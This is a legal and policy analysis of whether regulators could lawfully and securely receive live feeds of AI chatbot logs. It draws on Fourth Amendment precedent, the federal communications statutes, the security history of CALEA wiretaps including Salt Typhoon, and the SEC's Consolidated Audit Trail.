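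Another New York judge had earlier issued the ruling least favorable to users, *United States v. Heppner*. Rakoff (2026) held that a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged, and questioned whether users have substantial privacy interests in their chats. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to share data with regulators without a subpoena, according to Woods Rogers' *Your AI Chatbot Just Became a Federal Witness*, and the judge took this as a sign that the conversations were not confidential.

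*Heppner* is weak authority for giving a regulator live access to AI logs. Attorney-client privilege has its own strict confidentiality test, and a document that fails it can still have Fourth Amendment protection. The FBI also had a warrant when it seized the records from the defendant's home, and the judge ruled four months before the *Chatrie* decision.

Civil courts have both ordered and blocked disclosure of AI conversations. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld orders requiring OpenAI to give news organisations and other copyright plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). This shows that a court will order disclosure of a large sample when it considers the material relevant to a dispute. But the judge could weigh both sides' arguments first, and the plaintiffs received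 a fixed sample instead of a continuing supply. In June a New York state judge blocked a subpoena for one person's ChatGPT records because they were preparation for a lawsuit, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

### The regulator's best argument

*Chatrie* describes the warrant rule as one for law enforcement officials looking for evidence of a crime. A regulator would say that it has a different purpose. Courts have long applied less strict requirements to administrative searches, which are inspections for regulatory purposes. Three Supreme Court cases set most of the relevant limits.

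*New York v. Burger* (1987) is the case most favourable to regulators. Police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a state law aimed at car theft, and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the law because vehicle dismantling was a "closely regulated" business, whose owners can expect little privacy from inspectors. Even for such a business, the government must have a substantial interest in regulating it, inspections without warrants must be necessary, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion as a warrant would.

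In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a city rule that made hotel owners show their guest registers to any police officer on demand or risk jail. The Court objected that hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they had to comply. It did not question the duty to keep the registers. It also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, noting that it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards.

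*California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) is the best precedent for regular reporting. Federal rules required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, even without suspicion of a crime. The Court found this requirement reasonable as applied to the banks, which took part in the transactions and had to report only limited information about them. It did not decide whether the reports violated depositors' rights, because no depositor in the case had shown that the rule affected them. Two justices, whose votes the majority needed, warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial records can reveal a person's beliefs and associations.

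| | Raw chats | Flagged events | Aggregate statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Burger* | Probably fails, because a permanent feed of everything has no limits of time or scope | Might pass if the law defined a few grave dangers and AI became closely regulated | Probably passes, though the regulator would rarely need this exception |
| *Patel* | Fails unless the company can get a review before each transfer, which would defeat the purpose of a live feed | Could pass if the company can challenge the categories before the feed starts | Passes if the company can challenge the reporting demand |
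| *Shultz* | Little support, since the bank reports covered only large cash transactions | Some support, but a flag is less exact than a sum of money and may include a user's words | Strong support |

The case for treating frontier AI as a closely regulated industry is stronger than the case for hotels. In *Patel* the Court stressed that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare, and few people would say that about a model capable of helping to make a biological weapon. But the United States has no general licensing system for AI developers, and testing under the June 2026 executive order is voluntary. A law like the FRONTIER Act would strengthen the case for AI.

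A permanent feed would still be hard to justify as necessary. Junkyard inspectors needed surprise because a dealer can quickly get rid of stolen parts. A company would always know about a permanent feed, so it would offer no surprise. If regulators worry that the company will destroy evidence, the law can require it to preserve the logs while a judge considers the regulator's request.

A 2019 case about Airbnb is the closest existing test of a rule giving regulators ongoing access to AI logs. New York City passed an ordinance requiring home-sharing platforms to report every short-term rental each month, including the host's name, address and earnings, whether or not the city suspected a violation. In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y*, Engelmayer (2019) blocked the ordinance before it took effect. The city had argued that the companies' lawsuit was the review that *Patel* required. But the ordinance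 contained no procedure for reviewing the monthly demands, and JURIST's *Federal judge blocks New York City law requiring data disclosure* (2019) quotes that as one reason for the ruling.

The judge also objected to the quantity of data. Courthouse News reported that the ordinance would have produced a "wholesale replica" of most of Airbnb's database on more than 700,000 bookings, when the city had less intrusive tools such as targeted subpoenas. SDNY Blog's *Judge Engelmayer Enjoins on Fourth Amendment Grounds City Law Requiring Homesharing Platforms* quotes his comparison of the ordinance to an identical subpoena issued every month in perpetuity. A live feed of chats would deliver data more often and reveal much more. The decision was preliminary and does not bind other courts, but a judge asked to block an AI feed would very likely read it.

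### The company's rights and the user's rights

*Burger*, *Patel* and the Airbnb ruling concern the rights of businesses. The Airbnb judge found that a platform has its own reasons to keep customer records private, since competitors could exploit them and customers might leave. An AI company could make the same argument. It could also waive its rights by agreeing to give regulators live access to its logs, and closer regulation could reduce those rights.

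Neither event would eliminate the users' rights. Unlike a junkyard owner, a person asking about two medicines has not chosen to enter a regulated business. Before *Chatrie*, a regulator could argue that the records belonged only to the company. Now it would probably have to justify the search to the users as well, even if the company cooperated fully.

In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant refused to let a housing inspector in without a warrant, and the Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed one. But it allowed judges to issue such warrants under reasonable general standards, such as the age of the buildings in an area, without evidence of a violation in a particular home. A judge might similarly approve a plan to inspect a random sample of chats for a month to test a company's safeguards. The comparison is fair because homes also have strong constitutional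 protection, but reading chats can expose private thoughts that a housing inspection would not.

This argument would be at risk if the regulator had any way to pass chats to the police. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave positive results to the police. The hospital said its goal was treatment, but the Supreme Court found that the programme relied on the threat of prosecution and was unconstitutional without the patients' consent. A strict limit on passing chats to police would therefore help protect the regulator's legal authority as well as users' privacy.

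The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a company that screens and flags messages for its own reasons, and officials may generally repeat a search that a private party has already made. If the law compels the screening, however, the company may be acting as the government's agent. Officials might also exceed the company's search by reading a conversation that only its software has examined. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against an agent who opened email attachments that Google's software had matched to known child abuse images, because nobody at Google had opened them. Two other appeals courts had allowed similar searches because such matches are so exact. Those decisions would give less support to searches based on an AI classifier's flags, because a classifier estimates what a conversation means.

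### When the communications statutes apply

Two federal statutes protect electronic messages even where the Constitution does not. The Wiretap Act (Title III, as amended) restricts interception. The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose from storage, including to civil regulators and all other government agencies.

The Stored Communications Act covers companies that let people send and receive electronic communications, and companies that offer the public computer storage or processing. Pfefferkorn argues that AI services qualify and that prompts and replies are the "contents" of communications. She notes that courts have treated messages between a person and a website as communications for more than twenty years, although no human reads them at the other end. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, also want Congress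 to update the definitions to fit modern processing services. In the Maine case, the government's application cited the Act, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have just copied standard wording.

The Act's rule for processing companies protects content only if the company has no authority to use it for other purposes. A developer that trains models on its customers' chats might fall outside that rule, so users who allow training could lose some statutory protection.

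Where the Act applies, a provider may not give the government the contents of messages without an exception, such as consent or a life-threatening emergency. Officials generally need a warrant to force disclosure of recent messages. The Act's text allows weaker orders for some content, including messages more than 180 days old, but *Warshak* held that the government could not constitutionally use them to get email without a warrant. Pell and Salgado want Congress to replace these weaker orders with a single warrant rule.

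A civil regulator cannot get a criminal search warrant, so existing law gives it almost no reliable way to compel disclosure of chats. Congress could create a way by amending the Stored Communications Act. A state could not do so alone, because federal law would override a conflicting state mandate. The platforms in the Airbnb case made this argument, and the judge thought it would probably fail, but the city's ordinance required them to get hosts' consent to the disclosure.

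### Why it matters that the provider is a party

The Wiretap Act allows a party to a conversation to record it or to consent to someone else intercepting it. An AI company can log its own chats on this basis, since its model writes the replies. The Act's ban on revealing messages in transmission also exempts messages addressed to the provider. The Stored Communications Act allows disclosure with the consent of an intended recipient.

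If the AI company counts as the recipient of users' messages, it could arguably consent to a regulator's feed without asking them. Congress did not foresee a provider that takes part in the conversation, so the consent exceptions could let the company decide whether users keep their statutory protection.

Users have some good counterarguments. A person drafting a private letter with a chatbot is using a tool, like a word processor, and may not think of the developer as a correspondent. When a pharmacy runs its app on a developer's model, the conversation is more plausibly between the pharmacy and its customer. Federal courts in California have split over whether companies that run chat windows for other businesses are parties to the conversation or eavesdroppers. It is also doubtful that a company "consents" when a statute would fine it for refusing. Even valid consent under these Acts would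 not settle the users' Fourth Amendment claim.

### The line between live and stored data

The Wiretap Act governs acquiring messages during transmission, and the Stored Communications Act governs access to stored messages. The difference matters because live interception normally requires a wiretap order, which a civil regulator cannot get. The FCC made the same distinction in its 2025 order on CALEA.

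An AI company may not be able to keep a feed out of the Wiretap Act by saving each entry before sending it. In *United States v. Szymuszkiewicz* (2010), a tax official secretly set his supervisor's email account to forward him a copy of every message. He argued that he had only obtained stored messages, but the appeals court upheld his conviction for interception because the server copied each message within a second of its arrival. A program that forwards each new log entry to a regulator works in much the same way.

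A delay of several minutes might not be enough to keep live access outside wiretap law. New Jersey prosecutors once used a warrant for stored data to seek two suspects' new Facebook messages about every 15 minutes for 30 days. In *Facebook, Inc. v. State* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that this was the functional equivalent of a wiretap and required a wiretap order. The ruling rests on New Jersey law, and other courts could read the federal Wiretap Act more literally. But supporters of live access want regulators to see each log entry within minutes, which is very close to what the court held was equivalent to a wiretap.

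Inspecting saved logs daily or weekly would more clearly fall under the Stored Communications Act than a live feed would. The party exception might also exempt a live feed from the Wiretap Act. A regulator should not build a national system on either argument when Congress could specify which rules apply.

### Free speech

People may stop asking lawful questions about abortion, religion or politics if they think an official is reading their conversations. The First Amendment protects reading and private discussion. In its 2023 ruling on Google searches, the Colorado court said judges must examine warrants for such material with "scrupulous exactitude". Suarez and Mieczkowski think the argument is even stronger for prompts, which often contain whole paragraphs of a person's reasoning.

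The government could cite *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), in which the Supreme Court held that people could not sue over army surveillance merely because knowing about it discouraged them from speaking. A compulsory feed differs because the government would hold each user's words. *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) is a more useful comparison. California required charities to report the names of their major donors so that it could detect fraud. The Court struck down the rule because the state collected names from every charity but rarely used them to start an investigation. It accepted the goal of preventing fraud but required the data collection to fit that goal much more closely. A raw feed would have the same defect on a far larger scale, but a report limited to attempts to make nerve agents would not.

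AI companies could also object that the government is forcing them to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because the reports would require opinions on controversial subjects. But businesses routinely file factual reports with regulators, and the Airbnb judge thought the platforms' speech claim would probably fail. A regulator would have a strong case for asking how often a model refused requests about explosives, but a weaker one for requiring a company to count "extremist" conversations.

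### Trade secrets and takings

Logs can reveal valuable secrets, such as how a developer instructs its models, how its classifiers work, and what a business customer is planning. The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that such property can include trade secrets.

In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, the company had given the government data to get approval for pesticides. The Supreme Court found that the government could be liable for revealing data it had promised to keep confidential, but not for using data that the company had submitted knowing the government might use or disclose it. An AI law could therefore reduce the risk of liability by forbidding disclosure to competitors and stating in advance how the regulator may use the logs. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to reveal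 trade secrets without authority.

Access to company premises raises a different takings argument. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day. The Court also said that the government may generally require inspections as a condition of a permit. That principle would protect a regulator's terminal on company premises more securely if AI developers needed a licence, which they currently do not. Even if a company won, the usual remedy would be money, so takings objections are more likely to make live access more expensive than to prevent it.

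### Which forms of live access could survive

A live feed of statistics has the best chance of surviving a legal challenge. It might report each hour how many requests the service flagged as attempts to make a biological weapon and how many the model refused. If each count covered enough users to hide individuals, the government would learn almost nothing about any one of them. The company could also challenge the categories in court before the feed began. The law would still need to say whether the company must screen chats specially to produce the numbers or may use its existing screening.

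Courts could uphold a narrow feed of flagged events. In the legally safest version, an employee of the AI company would review the conversation before the company sent the regulator a description of the danger, without the user's words or name. The regulator would then need a judge's approval to read the full text, except in an emergency. Courts would be much less likely to uphold a feed that sent whole conversations whenever software gave them a high risk score.

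The legality of a query interface or a terminal on company premises would depend on what officials could see. Courts would treat counts much like other statistics, but reading chats would probably be a search of the users even if the regulator kept no copy. *Chatrie* makes it difficult to argue that a small sample is too little to count as a search. An inspection plan approved by a judge, as in *Camara*, would be the best defence against a legal challenge.

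A raw live stream of conversations is the form of access least likely to survive a court challenge. It would expose nearly every user's private thoughts without any suspicion of wrongdoing, and it would give the company no practical chance to object before each transfer. It would also probably resemble interception closely enough to need an exemption from the Wiretap Act. Congress could write that exemption, but the Fourth Amendment would still apply.

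## The security record of built-in wiretap access

Even if the courts upheld a live feed of AI logs, the companies and the regulator would have to keep intruders out of it, and the history of wiretap systems is discouraging. Intruders once used a telephone switch's wiretap function to spy on about 100 senior Greek officials, and hackers tied to China have copied material connected with American wiretap orders. CALEA gave such intruders a valuable target, but the published evidence does not show that it let the hackers tied to China in. They seem to have exploited well-known flaws that telephone companies had failed to fix.

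### The Greek wiretaps and the NSA's tests

In the Athens affair of 2004 and 2005, intruders listened to officials' private communications for ten months, according to Landau. Their targets included the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the heads of the interior and defence ministries. The intruders had put their own software on a switch whose built-in wiretap function followed a European standard modelled on CALEA's requirements.

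This is the clearest case of outsiders turning a mandated wiretap function against the people it was supposed to protect. The intruders first had to gain control of the switch, and with that much control they might have found another way to listen. But the function gave them a ready-made means of copying calls without the callers noticing. CALEA also requires taps to be unobtrusive, and the features that conceal them from suspects can also keep everyone from noticing an unlawful tap.

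The evidence about American switches comes from Dickie George, a former technical director at the NSA, who told Landau in a 2011 conversation that the agency had found security problems in every CALEA-compliant switch it tested. Manufacturers had to submit their switches to the NSA for testing if the Defense Department was going to use them.

That result is worrying, but it is second-hand. George's account does not include the number of switches, how serious the problems were, or whether switches without a wiretap function did any better. It is stronger evidence that manufacturers were selling insecure switches than that CALEA made them insecure.

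Outside the Defense Department, nobody had to run such tests. In 2011, Landau met FCC staff and asked whether their oversight of CALEA included threat modelling, a standard way to identify how an attacker might abuse a system. For most of the meeting they did not understand the question, and then they told her they had never thought about it. A revised version of the industry's wiretap standard, J-STD-025A, did not require authentication, a check on who was trying to access the intercepted calls and call data. Three civil-liberties groups had asked in 1997 for CALEA to wait until the industry had settled its security procedures, but the work went ahead anyway.

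### What the Salt Typhoon hackers took

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese government. According to the FCC, it broke into at least eight American communications companies as part of a campaign that reached dozens of countries. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) puts the number of American companies at nine or more, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen.

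The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal civilian cybersecurity agency, gave the first official account of the thefts in November 2024. They reported in a joint statement, published by CISA, that the hackers had copied "certain information" subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. The most recent official account, from the FBI (2025), is very similar and lists call records, a limited number of private communications, and "select information subject to court-ordered US law enforcement requests".

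The FBI has not said publicly whether the information was the orders themselves, from which China could learn whom the United States was watching, or the calls and records that carriers had collected to satisfy the orders. It also has not said how the hackers reached the information.

The FBI confirms that the group stole some private communications but does not say that it used wiretap systems to do so. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) goes further, reporting that investigators concluded in 2024 that the group had breached systems used for court-ordered surveillance. It adds that this breach let the hackers target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the presidential campaign.

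If the hackers did read the wiretap orders, China would have learned which of its agents the Americans had discovered and which were still safe. Landau considers such a loss roughly as bad as putting Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who spied for Moscow, in charge of the FBI's counterintelligence work on Russia.

The hackers obtained material connected with court-ordered surveillance. They probably got into the wiretap systems themselves, but officials have not confirmed this. The claim that CALEA caused the breach is an inference, and experts disagree about it.

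### Landau's case against the mandate

Landau regards a wiretap function as a security breach that engineers build in on purpose. The law can limit who may use it, but the equipment responds to anyone who has the right access. She thinks CALEA made that access easier to get in four ways:

- The rules let carriers deliver intercepted calls over the internet instead of leased lines, which are easier to secure.
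- Automation took most of the people out of the process, and hacking a system is easier than recruiting an insider.
- Carriers began to store wiretap orders centrally, so one intrusion could expose many more of them.
- Specialist companies now handle wiretaps for many smaller carriers, and a breach of one such company could affect all its clients.

She also argues that telephone companies have little commercial reason to pay for very secure wiretap software, because they do not depend on it to run their business. Few friendly experts get to examine the software and report its flaws. The people most motivated to look for flaws are spies and criminals, who keep what they find to themselves.

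The computer scientist Matt Blaze made a related argument to a House committee in April 2025. *Arguing Against CALEA* (Schneier, 2025) quotes his testimony that CALEA's requirements had hardly changed in thirty years, while the networks carriers had to protect had changed radically. An attack on a telephone network is now much like any other computer intrusion. Blaze called something like Salt Typhoon "inevitable". The Washington Times (2025) reports that he too blamed the removal of the person who once had to take part in each wiretap.

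The law still requires a carrier's employee to activate every tap, but an intruder who has taken over that employee's account can activate one too, so the requirement has lost much of its practical value.

These critics deserve some credit for predicting the problem. Nearly two decades before the breach came to light, Landau (2005) warned in *Security, Wiretapping, and the Internet* that extending CALEA to internet calls would endanger national security. The breach has also influenced people who were more open to government access, such as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. On a Lawfare podcast, he called it a "CALEA disaster" and a reminder of the worst case. He had also come to think better of lawful hacking, in which the police exploit existing flaws instead of having companies build in access.

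However, no technical details of the breach were public, so Landau writes only that CALEA "appears" to have made hacking easier. Her four points explain how the law could have led to Salt Typhoon, but they are not evidence of what the hackers did.

### The case for ordinary carelessness

In 2025 the FCC gave a simpler explanation, based on an advisory from the NSA and other agencies. The hackers had exploited publicly known flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses", and had not needed any previously unknown flaw. If this is right, the carriers were insecure in general, and the hackers might have got in even if Congress had never passed CALEA.

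A CISA-commissioned report that the government withheld for four years supports this view. It concluded in June 2022 that American telephone networks had "major structural vulnerabilities" and that attackers could readily compromise them from anywhere in the world. A former official told Gallagher that Salt Typhoon used one of the weaknesses in the report for early reconnaissance, though not to break in. Senator Ron Wyden argues that if the report had become public in 2022, Congress would have had time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks.

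The hackers may also have had help unrelated to wiretaps. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a House investigation into three Chinese state-owned companies that kept equipment and network connections in the United States. One company's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, although that alone does not show the company took part.

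T-Mobile has the same duties under CALEA as AT&T and Verizon, and the hackers got into its network too. But its staff had spent months looking for suspicious activity and caught the intrusion early. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the security chief and three colleagues ended it by cutting a compromised machine's cable at a data centre in Washington state. One company is a small sample, but if CALEA were the decisive weakness, T-Mobile should have suffered about as much as its competitors.

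The two explanations are compatible, since unfixed flaws explain how the hackers got in and Landau's argument helps explain why they found something so valuable. But wiretap records would exist without CALEA. Landau mentions Kevin Poulsen, a hacker who reached Pacific Bell's wiretap databases before the Act existed. She also cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report that Chinese hackers who breached Google had found years of information about surveillance targets. CALEA exempts most of Google's services.

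In Poulsen's day, however, telephone companies kept these databases at a few work centres in each city, so a single break-in exposed less. The fairest criticism of CALEA is therefore that it required every carrier to build a system that would attract intruders, often a more centralised one than before, and that no agency made sure the carriers were protecting it.

### The FCC orders carriers to secure their networks

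The FCC tried to correct this on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration. It ruled that section 105 of CALEA, the provision on who may activate a tap, also requires carriers to protect their networks from hackers. The FCC reasoned that if a carrier must ensure that interception happens only with lawful authority, it must stop anyone without that authority from intercepting calls, whether or not they work for the government.

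The ruling took effect at once. The FCC considered carriers unlikely to comply unless they took basic precautions such as changing default passwords, limiting each employee's access and requiring more than a password to log in. A carrier that left known flaws unfixed would also appear not to comply. These precautions had to cover the whole company, because an intruder can enter through a poorly protected office system or a supplier and then move towards the switches.

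At the same time, the FCC proposed wider rules that would have required broadcasters, satellite companies and many others to adopt cybersecurity plans. The FCC had not asked for public comment on the ruling, and Commissioner Brendan Carr dissented. Carr became chairman under the new administration. In February, three industry associations asked the FCC to reconsider the ruling, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, opposed their request.

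### The FCC changes its mind

On 20 November 2025 the FCC voted two to one to rescind the ruling and withdraw the proposed rules. Carr and Commissioner Olivia Trusty read section 105 as limited to interception during transmission. They also argued that the section covers interception within a carrier's "switching premises", so it could not support duties across the carrier's whole network. Finally, they argued that the FCC can enforce CALEA only through rules it has formally adopted, because Congress left direct enforcement of the statute to the courts.

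The majority also thought the ruling was bad policy because it placed the same vague duty on every carrier, whatever its size or risk, and did not tell carriers which flaws to fix first. Carr preferred cooperation. Carriers had agreed to fix vulnerable equipment faster, review who had access to their systems, search harder for intruders, and share what they learned. He also said he was told, when the ruling was adopted, that such regulation would discourage companies from working with the government.

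Commissioner Anna Gomez replied that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop hackers working for a foreign state. If voluntary cooperation were enough, she argued, Salt Typhoon would not have succeeded. She read section 105 as placing a positive duty on carriers. She had also offered to refine the requirements through a bipartisan process with public comment, which would have answered the complaint about haste, but her colleagues declined. Sen. Mark Warner also called voluntary measures insufficient in a statement on the day of the vote (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025).

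The majority's reading of "switching premises" is more convincing, because the phrase does not easily cover a company's email system. Its policy argument is weaker. The same order attributes Salt Typhoon to known flaws and avoidable weaknesses, and the January ruling required carriers to fix known flaws and take basic precautions. The majority praised carriers for doing several of these things voluntarily, so the disagreement was over whether anyone should be able to penalise a carrier that stopped.

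### Congress's chance to reverse the decision

Senator Maria Cantwell then asked GAO whether the FCC should have sent its decision to Congress. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to submit new rules to both houses and to the head of GAO before they take effect. The FCC replied that it had only reconsidered an earlier order, which is closer to deciding a case than to making a rule.

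In *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Order on Reconsideration* (2026), issued on 29 July, GAO's general counsel disagreed with the FCC and concluded that the rescission was a rule, which the FCC had to submit under the Act. The general counsel reasoned that the rescission applied to every carrier rather than resolving a dispute about particular companies, set out how the FCC would interpret CALEA in future, and removed carriers' existing duties.

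Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress has 60 days to use a special procedure to pass a resolution disapproving a rule. If the president signs the resolution, the rule has no effect. Hart-Curran (2026) explains in *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* that the agency then cannot issue another rule in substantially the same form, and that courts cannot review actions taken under the Act. Disapproving the FCC's withdrawal of the January ruling would presumably revive the ruling and make it difficult for the FCC to withdraw it again.

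If the January ruling were revived, carriers could argue that it was invalid for the same reason as the rescission. GAO reasoned that the ruling had also worked like a rule, but did not decide whether the FCC should have sent the ruling to Congress too.

A reversal is unlikely in any case. The resolution would need the signature of the president whose FCC chairman led the rescission, or enough votes to override a veto. No such resolution appears to have emerged by early December 2026. The FCC is also unlikely to reverse itself. *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a pending nomination would give Republicans a three-to-one majority.

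Congress has mostly considered milder measures. Wyden proposed a bill to make the FCC fully implement mandatory security rules under CALEA, according to TechRadar's *Salt Typhoon hack*. About a year after the breach became public, CyberScoop's *The Congressional remedy for Salt Typhoon?* found that Congress and federal agencies had taken few concrete steps to prevent another.

On 24 September 2026 a bipartisan group of senators proposed a voluntary framework that would set out best practices and let independent bodies certify the companies that follow them (DiMolfetta 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*). Customers could use certification to identify carriers that take security seriously. But a carrier that did not want to spend the money could ignore the framework, and Gomez had raised the same objection to the FCC's approach. Prospects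 for any new law worsened in November, when Democrats boycotted a Senate committee meeting at which Republicans advanced several cybersecurity bills.

### What an intruder could learn from a feed of AI logs

A raw feed of AI logs would expose nearly everyone's conversations to an intruder, not only those of people under a wiretap order. If a regulator received feeds from several developers, an intruder who broke into its systems could find a senator's medical worries or an engineer's unreleased designs without breaking into each developer.

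The regulator's activity would be just as interesting to a foreign intelligence service. Its searches would show which attacks the government feared. A list of flagged conversations would show what its detectors could recognise, and therefore what they missed. Someone planning an attack could study the flags and reword their requests to avoid detection. A feed limited to flagged events would expose far fewer innocent people, but it would also gather the most dangerous conversations in one place.

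Government agencies are not especially safe places to keep such material. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity in one of its surveillance systems, which stored data from pen registers and similar tools. Bloomberg Government's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026) reports that the system also held personal information about the subjects of investigations. The intruders probably obtained the phone numbers of people the bureau was monitoring, and the FBI found that they got in through a third party. The *Wall Street Journal* reported a suspected link to China, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm.

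The FBI has long experience of counterintelligence and still lost data about its own targets, so a new AI regulator could lose data too. This breach is in some ways a better guide than Salt Typhoon to the risk of an AI feed, because it happened at the agency receiving the data.

### How much risk a feed would add

AI companies already keep these logs, and intruders can already try to steal them, so the relevant risk of a live feed to regulators is the risk it adds. Comparing the feed with a world in which nobody stores the conversations would exaggerate its danger.

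Suppose five developers each have a 2 percent chance a year of losing their logs to an intruder. On average, intruders would steal one company's logs every ten years. If a regulator keeps a full copy of all five sets and has the same 2 percent chance of a breach, the expected loss doubles. A breach at the regulator is about a fifth as likely as a breach somewhere among the five companies, but it exposes five times as much. These figures are invented, but they show that a copy can double the expected loss even if it is no easier to steal than the originals.

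Deleting the regulator's copy quickly would greatly reduce what a thief could take in a single break-in. If a company kept conversations for five years and the regulator kept them for one week, someone who broke into the regulator once would get less than half a percent of what the company holds. But this protects only against a quick theft. The Athens intruders stayed for ten months, and an intruder with access to a live feed for that long would collect ten months of conversations even if the regulator deleted its copy every night. Live access is therefore riskier than an occasional inspection. A terminal at the company's offices would add much less risk because it creates no second copy.

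A feed would also add a permanent route out of the systems where a company keeps its users' conversations, and engineers would have to protect it at both ends.

### Security duties to write into the law

Landau proposes technical safeguards for wiretap systems that would suit AI logs equally well. She recommends keeping the software that controls access separate from other programs, requiring a physical security token to log in, and requiring two people to open access. Above all, she wants skilled teams to attack the system before it goes into use and to keep attacking it afterwards, as Google has done with its own systems since its 2010 breach.

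The history of CALEA suggests further duties that Congress should set before any data moves.

| What happened with wiretaps | What an AI mandate should require |
|---|---|
| Carriers built the systems before anyone had settled how to secure them | No live data until an independent team has tested the system and engineers have fixed the serious flaws |
| The FCC did not require security tests | New tests every year and after each major change, with a summary for the public |
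| The FCC limited section 105 to switching premises and data in transit | Protection for stored logs, the feed and every system or supplier connected to it |
| The FCC decided it could not enforce section 105 without rules | A named enforcement agency and a deadline for its rules |
| Intruders broke into the FBI's own surveillance system | The same standards and tests for the regulator, with quick deletion of its copies |
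| The Athens intruders listened for ten months | Constant monitoring for unusual use, and a way to cut the feed immediately |

T-Mobile's staff could disconnect a compromised machine without asking anyone, and an AI company should be able to cut the regulator's feed just as quickly. But a company could falsely claim an intrusion to hide something. The law could let the company disconnect first, then require it to notify the regulator within an hour and preserve the log entries the regulator didn't receive. An outside examiner could then check whether the threat was real.

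Testing the regulator raises a similar problem, because an agency has little reason to publicise its own failures. The testers should therefore report to Congress as well as to the agency, and be able to suspend the feed if the agency leaves a serious flaw unfixed. Congress should fund the yearly cost of this testing in the same law. It should also put the main duties in the statute itself, since the FCC's attempt to add them to CALEA by interpretation lasted only ten months.

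## Financial regulators' standing access to company data as an alternative model

American financial regulators already have much of the standing access that supporters of an AI log feed want. They can examine companies' records without suspecting anyone and without asking a judge, neither of which CALEA permits. Finance is therefore a better guide than wiretapping to how an AI regulator might work, but it offers little support for live access. The Securities and Exchange Commission proposed real-time reporting of stock orders in 2010 and abandoned it two years later. It created a database without real-time reporting instead, and has since removed investors' names from it.

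### How the Consolidated Audit Trail works

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database of orders for American stocks and stock options. Before it existed, regulators relied heavily on asking brokers for trading records, at first on paper forms called "blue sheets" and later electronically. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that these records show only completed trades. That makes them of little use for detecting spoofing, in which a trader moves the price by placing orders and cancelling them before they are filled.

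Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 500 shares. The broker passes the order to a second firm, which sends it to an exchange. The investor buys 300 shares there and cancels the rest of the order. Each company reports its own part of this sequence, and together the reports cover the original order, every transfer, the trade and the cancellation. The CAT's software uses order identifiers in the reports to join them in a "daisy chain", which it gives a single number. A separate code, normally derived from the customer's tax number, lets regulators follow one customer across several brokers without seeing a name.

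In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to take in about 14.6 trillion records a year, but it took in 154 trillion in 2024. That is roughly 600 billion each trading day, more than 200 times the number of daily ChatGPT messages in mid-2025, so volume alone would not stop a regulator from collecting AI logs. Detecting misuse in them would be harder. A computer can look for spoofing with fairly simple rules because every order consists of fixed fields such as price, quantity and time, but no such rule can reliably tell a dangerous chemistry question from a student's.

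Staff at the SEC, FINRA and the stock exchanges, which also regulate their own members, can query the CAT. The system must verify each user, limit what they can see based on their job, encrypt the data and log activity. Staff may use the data only for surveillance and regulation, so an exchange cannot use its competitors' data to win business. Private litigants cannot use the CAT.

No judge approves these searches. In the 2026 release, the SEC asked the public what standard its staff should have to meet before opening the data. It also asked how to stop an official from monitoring someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". These are the right questions, but the SEC asked them almost two years after the exchanges had finished the system.

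### Why the SEC gave up real-time reporting

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Investigators needed almost five months to publish a full explanation. The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail on 26 May, according to the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. The proposal would have required exchanges and brokers to send most of the information in real time or close to it.

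The estimated cost was $4 billion. The law firm WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts the Consolidated Audit Trail Rule* reports that many of the 56 commenters questioned whether real-time reporting was appropriate and objected to the cost and the amount of data. By February 2012 the SEC was backing away from real-time reporting, according to Flanagan's *SEC Retreats on Real-Time Monitoring* (2012).

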